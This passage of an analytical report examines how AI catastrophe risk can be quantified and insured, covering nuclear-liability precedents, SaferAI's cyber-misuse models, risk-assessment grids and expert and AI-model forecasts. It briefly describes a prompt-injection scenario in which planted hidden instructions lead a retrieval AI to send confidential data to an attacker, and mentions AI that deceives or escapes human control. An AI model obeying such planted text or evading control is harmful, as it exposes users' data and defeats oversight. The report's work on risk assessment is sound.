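Modellers have started to work on the excluded part. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, sorts possible disasters into six "event families" so that an insurer can see which of its policies each would affect. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage, and that losses would reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and investors fled. GovAI's summary of the study says that cover worth billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Measurements of AI systems don't yet help much in estimating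 how often catastrophes would happen. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds that tests built on standard benchmarks fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Gallagher Re also cites data showing that the average time before attackers exploit a published software flaw fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, so claims from 2018 reflect a different risk from today's.

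### The nuclear precedent

American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance, capped their liability and committed the government to covering some of the damages beyond what the insurance paid. Private insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which sends its own engineers to inspect plants and charges more where they find problems.

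*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Their liability for catastrophes would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. It would be exclusive, so nobody else in the supply chain would have to insure the same risk. It would also be capped, because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. Insurance would be compulsory, because a company with $10 billion has no financial reason to treat a $100 billion accident as worse than a $10 billion one. Trout adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate the danger most. With insurance, developers would pay a known premium now instead of facing an uncertain cost later.

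In his 2025 article Trout, who by then worked for AIUC, proposes requiring only the few leading developers to insure, each for at least about $2 billion and only against catastrophes. They could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has no independent view of the risk. From his conversations with insurers, he expects that some would cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, but that few would go much beyond $500 million. At 10%, an insurer breaks even, before its costs, if it pays in full once every ten years. Ordinary cyber cover typically costs 0.05–0.5%, so the insurer breaks even with one full payout every 200 to 2,000 years. The gap reflects the insurers' ignorance as much as their estimate of the danger. To reach $2 billion, Trout would have the developers form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly,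 or have the government threaten to make existing insurers form a pool.

He supports the case with a 1981 study that inferred the risk of reactor core damage from nuclear insurance premiums. The premiums implied that a core would be damaged once in 400 reactor-years, fifty times as often as the Reactor Safety Study had calculated, and a 1992 review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Over the longer record, however, five power-reactor cores melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That rate, one in 4,000, is a tenth of what the premiums implied and five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The comparison is rough because a core can be damaged without melting, plants became safer after 1979, and premiums include a margin for costs and uncertainty. Still, the insurers erred on the side of caution, as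 one would expect, since they would have had to pay for an accident.

In other fields, insurers have fared better against dangers they had anticipated. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers of business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout therefore suggests the mandate could also require a systematic search for new threats, like the American terrorism exercise. Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that cyber insurers have struggled to tell safe companies from unsafe ones. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that even a crude premium based on a developer's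 size would discourage the developer from expanding too fast.

The cap is the weakest part of the precedent. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover than in 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts the total under the Paris Convention at €1.5 billion, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. A $2 billion policy would pay for 2% of the AIUC study's $100 billion catastrophe. The insurer would lose the same $2 billion in a $2 trillion disaster, so it has no reason to study the difference between the two.

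Trout answers that precautions probably stop increasing beyond a certain level of damage, which he put at around $200 billion in 2024. This is plausible if the same measures prevent both large and very large accidents. Containment buildings may do this, but a filter that stops customers from misusing a chatbot may do nothing against a model that escapes its developer's control.

Trout suggests that for harm too large to insure, the government could charge developers a premium and pay the victims itself. He says prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might be used to set that premium, though he thinks they need considerable work first. Prediction markets could not price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet.

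## AI-assisted cyberattacks: a quantified model and the curve it does not give

An insurer who wants to price AI-assisted crime needs to know how often attacks will succeed and what they will cost. AI developers mostly publish their models' scores on tests of dangerous skills. Touzet and colleagues point out that a test score is only an input to a risk model, because it includes neither the likelihood nor the amount of harm. Their organisation, SaferAI, has tried to model the steps from test scores to harm for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more damage nine kinds of attack would do each year if the attackers had AI.

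### Four factors and nine kinds of attack

For each kind of attack, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI attracts 20% more groups, lets each group make 10% more attempts, raises the success rate to 3%, and increases the damage per successful attack by 20%, the expected damage rises to about $238 million a year. Several modest changes can therefore together more than double the damage.

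The nine scenarios are phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), counts 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. The team removed unrealistic combinations and favoured those that had occurred before. This makes estimation easier, because a multiplier is useless when the present number of attempts is zero. The method therefore can't handle amateurs who use AI to sabotage a uranium plant, which none attempt today.

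To estimate the probability of success, the team splits each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. As in a reactor's event tree, the attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Experts estimate each step's probability of success, assuming that the previous step worked and that the attacker's AI has a given level of skill. This partly answers the objection that models wrongly treat the steps of an attack as independent. But the team does not link the number of attackers to their success rate, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. If 50 groups with a 1% success rate and 150 groups with a 3% rate are equally likely, multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate underestimates the expected number of successful groups by 20%.

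The model starts from a baseline without useful AI, drawn from police and industry statistics, case studies and expert advice. In the baseline for ransomware against small companies, attackers have a 50% chance (range 20% to 90%) of running their program on the victim's machines. They then have a 70% chance of gaining administrator access and a 90% chance of collecting files worth stealing. According to the accompanying notes, all three figures rest on weak sources.

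The team tested its review process by changing these figures to 85%, 90% and 25% before sending the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three and suggested 60% for the first. The result is encouraging, but the expert knew that some figures might be false, and catching a gross error does not show that the original figures were right.

### From test scores to crime

The models use two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to represent AI capability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked, for example, how often a criminal group would succeed at a step of an attack if its AI could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones, but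 nothing harder.

Nine human experts, out of 43 approached, took part in a Delphi study on ransomware against small companies. They made estimates alone, discussed them and then estimated again. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One model required about 50 such estimates from each expert, which could take up to a month of part-time work.

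The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because only probabilities are capped at 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average ought to have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert.

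For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, five professional profiles and asking it the same kind of questions. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison with human experts was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

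A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers by drawing random values many times and collecting the results. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for each of the four factors from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Using the same expert for all four factors preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

### More damage in seven of nine scenarios

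With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. With an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, expected damage was considerably higher still. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase at the 2025 level, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate rests on general reasoning about what else an AI that solves hacking puzzles could do.

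Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. However, Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities they used a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate for a ransom has a best guess of $2 million and a range from $1 million to $20 million. The average is $4.8 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $2.5 million but narrows the range to between $1.5 million and $4 million, the average falls to $2.6 million. AI then appears to reduce the damage by almost half, even though the estimate of the typical ransom rose. The simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the two decreases are weak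 evidence that AI hinders attackers.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution probably lowers them. The team recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions and regards them as a starting point for criticism.

These results have also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% by October 2025. The best score on BountyBench at that time was 12.5%. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results labelled "state of the art" now describe AI that is a year out of date. The results for an AI that solves every task may be closer to the present, but the method can't go further, because once models solve nearly all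 the tasks, further progress no longer changes their score. The experts then have to start again with a harder benchmark.

### Uncertainty about an average

For each scenario, the study plots a probability density curve for the average yearly damage in money. The width of the curve shows how unsure the experts are about that average. The curve is not a forecast of next year's losses, though an insurer might read it as one. According to the methodology paper, the randomness in the simulation reflects uncertainty about the factors, "not run-to-run outcome variability".

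Two invented kinds of attack show what is missing.

| | Frequent small attacks | One rare large attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern | 100 a year, each costing $1 million | one a century, costing $10 billion |
| Average yearly damage | $100 million | $100 million |
| Damage in a typical year | $80 million to $120 million | none |
| Chance of more than $1 billion in a year | practically zero | about 1% |

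Suppose the experts are 90% sure in both cases that the average lies between $50 million and $200 million. The method may then produce the same hump for both. For the frequent attacks, the hump is also a reasonable forecast of next year's damage. For the rare attack, the damage in any year is almost certain to be either zero or $10 billion, both of which are outside the range. An analyst could be 95% confident that the rare attack's expected damage exceeds $50 million a year, even though the chance of any damage next year is about 1%.

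The methodology paper is not always clear about this distinction. Its abstract offers claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", while its introduction gives the example of being 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The simulation supports only the second kind of claim. The cyber study also describes the humps' growing width at higher levels of AI as an increase in "tail risk". These are the tails of the experts' beliefs about an average, and those beliefs could be widely spread even if every attack cost the same.

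### What a curve would need

Multiplying the models' first three factors gives the yearly number of successful attacks, which is half of what a frequency-consequence curve needs. The other half is the distribution of damage per attack, but the fourth factor gives only the average.

Suppose there are ten successful attacks a year, each costing at least $1 million, and the damage follows a Pareto distribution, which is common in insurance. The yearly frequency of attacks costing more than x million dollars is then 10 / x^a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail. The table compares a fairly heavy tail with a heavier one.

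| Damage above | Yearly frequency, a = 1.2 | Yearly frequency, a = 0.9 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 0.63 | 1.26 | 2 |
| $100 million | 0.040 | 0.16 | 4 |
| $1 billion | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 8 |
| $10 billion | 0.00016 | 0.0025 | 16 |
| $100 billion | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 32 |

An attack that costs more than $1 billion happens once in 400 years in one case and once in 50 years in the other, but the median attack costs $1.8 million in the first and $2.2 million in the second. An expert who has seen only ordinary attacks could hardly tell the two cases apart.

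The choice of tail also affects the average that the experts have to estimate. If no attack can cost more than $1 trillion, the average yearly damage is about $57 million for the lighter tail and $310 million for the heavier one. Attacks above $1 billion account for about 70% of the $310 million, so an expert who forgot about them would underestimate the average, as would an insurer whose record is too short to include such losses.

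Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They think damage per attack is likely to have a fat tail and that people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events intuitively. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to the expected harm. In the methodology paper, they add that the method probably underestimates the total risk if tails are fat, and they recommend modelling the tails separately.

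They also mention that a simulation with two loops could produce a curve, but they left it out to keep their first attempt simple. The outer loop draws one set of values for the uncertain factors, such as ten attacks a year and a = 1.2. The inner loop uses these values to simulate many years of attacks and counts how often the losses exceed each amount, which gives one curve. Repeating both loops gives a family of curves like those Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactors. If the two tails in the table are equally likely, the mean frequency of attacks with losses above $1 billion is about once in 90 years, and almost nine tenths of it comes from the heavier tail.

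Adding a loop is easy, but someone still has to supply the shape of the tail. The team could ask experts what share of successful attacks would cost more than $100 million or $1 billion, instead of asking for the average damage. They could check answers about the world without AI against past losses, although victims often don't report attacks and there are few very large losses. For attacks with AI, the experts would have to judge whether it mainly produces more attacks of the usual kind or makes much larger ones possible. Twice as many attacks would double the frequency at every point on the curve. Lowering a from 1.2 to 0.9 would also double the frequency at $10 million, but would multiply it by 32 at $100 billion. A regulator might respond to more attacks of the usual kind with more police, and to a shift toward larger attacks with limits on who may use the AI.

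The curve also depends on whether many attacks happen at once, a danger insurers call accumulation risk. The four factors give the same average yearly damage whether criminals attack a thousand companies in one week or over a decade, but a disastrous year is more likely if the attacks all come in one week.

A curve for all AI-assisted cybercrime would have to cover far more than nine scenarios. The team says its models cannot show the change in total global cyber risk, because it had to define each scenario narrowly to make the estimates credible. Adding models together could also count some losses twice. For example, the model for criminals who sell stolen access already includes losses from their customers' ransomware attacks, which a general ransomware model could include again.

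The method favors attacks with a history, which is a further problem for the right-hand end of the curve. Even a small number of new attacks could account for most of the risk of an extreme loss. In defense of the method, Murray and colleagues argue that entirely new attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which may be true of the average loss.

### Broad coverage in coarse bands

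Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues make the opposite trade-off in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They want assessors to look at every major way an AI system could harm society, even if each estimate is rough, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to a less important one. They start from the probabilistic risk assessment used for reactors and spacecraft.

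Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they construct scenarios that lead step by step to harm. In one example, an AI adds outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the AI retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors also have to consider harm from an AI that does something dangerous very well, from one that fails, and from combinations of the two.

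They then place each scenario in one of six severity classes, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood classes, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion over the assessment period. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that such wide bands avoid false precision about events that have never happened. A table converts each pair of classes into a risk level from 0 to 9.

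Because this scheme records severity and likelihood separately, it can distinguish a rare $10 billion attack from frequent small ones, which SaferAI's averages cannot do. But its likelihood scale ends at certainty, so an attack that happens once a year falls into the same class as one that happens 100 times a year, unless the assessor treats a year's attacks as one scenario.

For each group of the system's characteristics, the summary gives the highest risk level of any scenario. This keeps less serious scenarios from diluting the worst one, as they would in an average, but adding up frequencies would also avoid that. Because the summary, like a risk matrix, does not add them up, fifty possible disasters of equal severity and likelihood get the same risk level as a single one.

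A second output comes closer to a curve. It is a grid that counts the scenarios in each combination of severity and likelihood, so the 50 disasters would appear as a 50 in one box. An analyst could add up the likelihoods from the most severe class downwards to get a rough stepped curve, with an upper and a lower limit at each step.

Errors could then move the staircase in either direction. The characteristics on the list overlap by design, so assessors may count the same disaster under several of them, which raises the total. When assessors in a team still disagree after discussion, the scheme uses the highest estimate, which also raises the total. But assessors only sample the possible scenarios, and every disaster they overlook lowers the total.

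## AI on the diagram: recorded incidents and expert forecasts

Filling in a grid like that takes a team of assessors for every AI system. For AI as a whole, an analyst could already plot some existing material. Public databases list accidents and crimes in which AI played a part, some of them fatal, and several groups have published forecasts of much larger disasters. The recorded incidents belong at the left end of an F-N diagram and most of the forecasts at the far right, with little in between.

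### Deaths on record

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three databases for incidents in which AI may have caused deaths. More than 50 involved robots, and well over 30 of these were crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas. About 15 involved weapons or other military uses. The rest include deaths of people following a navigation app's directions and two suicides that observers have linked to chatbots. These counts don't include the number of deaths in each incident, which an F-N curve requires. Car crashes and suicides usually kill one person or a few, so most of the incidents would be at the far left of the diagram.

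It is often unclear whether AI caused the death. In many of the Tesla crashes, nobody has established whether Autopilot was on. Most industrial robots run on ordinary programming, and in almost all the military cases a human decided to fire. This uncertainty matters most for the incidents with the most deaths. In two entries, YouTube's recommendations allegedly helped to radicalise people who then carried out terrorist attacks, and others concern the software that the Israeli army uses to identify targets in Gaza. Counting all the deaths in such cases extends the curve much further to the right than counting only deaths that a machine caused directly. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, which keeps the curve short.

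The databases also miss or distort many harms. Hoffmann studied the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents and near misses since its launch in November 2020. It depends on journalists, so it contains too many incidents that make good stories. One entry may combine several events, which makes separate deaths look like one large accident. The database also misses harms that aren't distinct events, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in schools. Most entries have nothing to do with deaths. Of the 346 incidents recorded for 2025, 179 involved fake voices, videos or images of real people, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026).

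A rising count is hard to interpret as well. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using twice as much AI. Regulators can tell these explanations apart for self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars drive. For deepfakes or hiring software, nobody knows the number of uses. An F-N curve counts accidents per year, so it can rise because people use more AI, even if each use is no riskier than before.

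Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, and that these may reveal something about larger risks. This is reasonable if small and large losses have the same causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 AI incidents a year kill at least one person. If the curve has a slope of minus 1, an incident that kills at least a million people happens once in 50,000 years. If the slope is minus 2, it happens once in 50 billion years. A record of mostly single deaths is not enough to determine the slope. A car crash also can't grow into a disaster with a million deaths, which would have to come from something like an engineered virus. Small outbreaks and failed attacks would therefore be more useful evidence than the crashes that dominate the record.

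### What a clean record is worth

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses terrorist attacks that use AI and cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. According to the article, there is still time to act before the first big tragedy of this kind. The absence of such an attack is also weak evidence.

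As with the dams and the Moon, if no event occurs in T years, the 95% upper bound on a steady yearly rate is about 3/T. The AI Incident Database is about six years old. If it contained no such attack, and any that happened would have been recorded, the upper bound would be about one attack every two years.

Britain's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a chemical site is a chance of one in 5,000 a year. Confirming from experience that AI meets the same limit would take 15,000 years without such an accident, under constant conditions.

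Suppose the use of AI doubles every year and the frequency of disasters grows in proportion. Last year then counts as half a year at today's level, the year before as a quarter, and so on. However long the record, it is equivalent to at most two years at today's level, so the upper bound never falls below 1.5 disasters a year. This bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower.

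Engineers can gather evidence about rare dam failures sooner by observing many dams at once. Observing many copies of an AI model saves less time because the copies share the same faults. A year without an accident across a million copies is good evidence against a fault that strikes each copy at random, but it is little better than the same record from one copy as evidence against a fault that would appear in every copy on the same day.

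### 272 experts and 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi procedure, as SaferAI did for ransomware, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk within their field, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five classes of harm that AI might do by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For deaths and injuries, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" means more than a million. These distributions are closer to a frequency-consequence curve than the averages in SaferAI's models are. If an expert gives 20 points to "catastrophic" and 30 to "severe", that expert puts the chance of severe harm or worse at 50%. Adding the points for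 each lower class in turn gives a rough stepped curve.

One scenario, "business as usual", assumes that companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. The other assumes cost-effective safeguards. Under business as usual, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

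| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With cost-effective safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

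"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems' abilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm results from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals.

The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, not how much the experts disagree or how likely they are to be right. If 50 experts put a risk at 3% and another 50 put it at 40%, the average is 21.5% and its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 25%, although no expert gave an estimate near that range. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply on the chance of catastrophe.

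They also acknowledge that the panel may be more worried than the profession as a whole. Some participants nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 people whom the team invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey. Each participant rated only the risks in their own field, which they may have chosen because it worried them.

### From a forecast to a point on the diagram

To plot such a forecast, one has to convert a probability over several years into a yearly frequency, F. If the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is 10% and the rate is steady, then e^(−5F) = 0.9, so F is about 0.021, or 2.1% a year. That is roughly two million times the limit of one in 100 million a year obtained by extending the British line for chemical sites to a million deaths.

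MIT Sloan, whose researchers took part in the study, describes such risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds", and Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many frameworks. The factor of two million is only an illustration, not a measure of how far the risks exceed those thresholds. The British line applies to one industrial site, while the forecast covers all the AI in the world. The British line also counts only deaths, while the study's top class includes a loss of $100 billion, "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts had to choose the highest class that any type of harm reached, so a purely financial disaster counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The forecast chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment stays above 10% even with safeguards, but few people would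 expect them to kill a million people in one event.

The harm may build up over many events rather than come from one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. At that rate, ordinary cybercrime would cost more than $100 billion over five years, with or without AI. An expert considering the total would put cybercrime in the top class, but one considering a single attack might not.

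The 24 risks overlap, so their frequencies can't be added up. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all depended on the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

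Assuming a steady rate is also a problem, because a 10% chance every five years would mean an 88% chance within a century, which nobody in the study claimed. Some experts may think that the next few years will decide whether AI is dangerous and that the risk will fall afterwards. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Even if only one in 1,000 of the catastrophes that the experts had in mind would kill a million people at once, the forecast would still be 2,000 times over the extended line. But exceeding the line provides no information about AI, because almost any set of answers to the survey would have exceeded it. To meet the line, the average answer would have to be about one in 20 million over five years. Someone who distributes 100 points in whole numbers can give nothing between zero and 1%, and 1% is already 200,000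 times the limit. If 99 experts out of 100 gave zero and the last gave a single point, the average would still be 2,000 times the limit.

### Catastrophe and extinction as separate points

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, used narrower definitions. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions) exchanged arguments and estimates. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked separately about extinction. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster estimated a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. AI experts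 gave 12% and 3%.

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked respondents when AI would first cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the general public gave 35%. The experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity.

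The next table shows these forecasts converted in the same way as the Delphi result. The conversions are illustrative and assume that each rate stays constant over the period.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | Chance | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Public, 2026 | 35% by 2050 | 1 in 57 |
| | Experts, 2026 | 62% by 2050 | 1 in 25 |
| | Superforecasters, 2026 | 70% by 2050 | 1 in 20 |
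| More than 10% of humanity dies | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 |
| | AI experts, 2022 | 12% by 2100 | 1 in 610 |
| | Experts, 2026 | 2% by 2050 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Everyone dies | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| | AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree about events with 50 deaths, with the superforecasters slightly more pessimistic. The 2022 groups differ by a factor of about six on catastrophe and about eight on extinction. The comparison mixes two surveys with different participants, but it suggests that much of the dispute about AI risk concerns the right-hand end of the curve.

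A curve through the points is also very flat. Between 50 and 800 million deaths, the 2026 experts' yearly rate falls by a factor of only about 50, whereas on a line with a slope of minus 1 it would fall by a factor of 16 million. The average number of deaths per year therefore depends almost entirely on the point that forecasters know least about. Events with 50 deaths contribute about two deaths a year to that average, while a one in 1,200 chance per year of 800 million deaths contributes more than 600,000.

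This could be because an AI system able to escape human control might do nearly unlimited damage, in which case large disasters would not be much rarer than moderate ones. It could also be because people who think an event very unlikely may write down 1%, having little practice with smaller numbers. Some of the institute's panel argued that smaller disasters would alarm governments into taking protective measures before anything killed 10% of humanity, which would make the curve steeper.

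The points also depend on assumptions about AI progress. The median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and at 1% if it matches or surpasses the best humans. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%. Since nobody knows in advance which case will occur, an accurate diagram would show separate points for each.

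The forecasters, like the compilers of incident records, also disagreed about which disasters to attribute to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others regarded nuclear war or a natural pandemic as a danger separate from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI.

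### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can answer long questionnaires that would tire people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026. Four leading models estimate the chances of various disasters over periods from six months to several decades, and the dashboard shows the median. In the first results, the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

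Because there are several horizons, one can check whether the yearly rate is steady. It isn't.

| Period | Average yearly rate implied by the medians |
| --- | --- |
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 1 in 10,000 |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | about 1 in 700 |
| 2031 to 2050 | about 1 in 350 |
| 2051 to 2100 | about 1 in 700 |

The rate in the fourth row of a chart like this is little help in estimating the rate in the first. A single frequency (F) for AI catastrophe would hide an almost thirtyfold difference, so every point needs a date, which an analyst can usually leave out for a dam.

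The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also forecasts the harm from AI-related incidents, including cyberattacks and epidemics that people cause. These forecasts concern cumulative harm, so a thousand incidents with 100 deaths each count the same as one with 100,000. They correspond to an insurer's curve for the year's total losses, whereas an F-N curve would distinguish the two cases.

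The studies are also hard to put on one axis because their thresholds combine deaths and financial damage at different rates. AIRO treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equivalent, which implies $2.2 million per death. The top class of the Delphi study starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion implies $2 billion per death. Nobody meant these figures as prices for a life, but anyone who plots all three thresholds by death toll implicitly accepts them.

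The models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute trusts them partly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions, which are resolved soon enough to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how far this skill carries over to less ordinary questions as an open problem. About a year before the July 2026 result, models did much worse when the institute tested them on conditional questions, about what would happen if something else happened first.

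### An event that can happen only once

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, improved forecasting by asking for precise predictions with deadlines and then checking them. Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" for predictions of human extinction.

A common rule for scoring forecasts would favour low probabilities of human extinction whether or not the danger was real, because nobody would be left to calculate the scores if extinction happened. The rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. If humanity still exists at the deadline, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, and a forecast of zero gets the best possible score.

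Extinction can happen at most once, so we can't observe its frequency, and "once in 2,600 years" makes no sense for it. The table's figure of 1 in 2,600 can only be the probability of extinction in a given year if humanity has survived until then, and that probability is a degree of belief.

Degrees of belief can still be tested against outcomes. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should see about ten of them happen. If 100 do, that person's small probabilities deserve little trust. This test works even for events that can happen only once, such as a particular election. But it measures a forecaster's skill on questions with known answers, and no track record can test the assumption that this skill carries over to forecasts of extinction.

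### Wide bands, or no points at all

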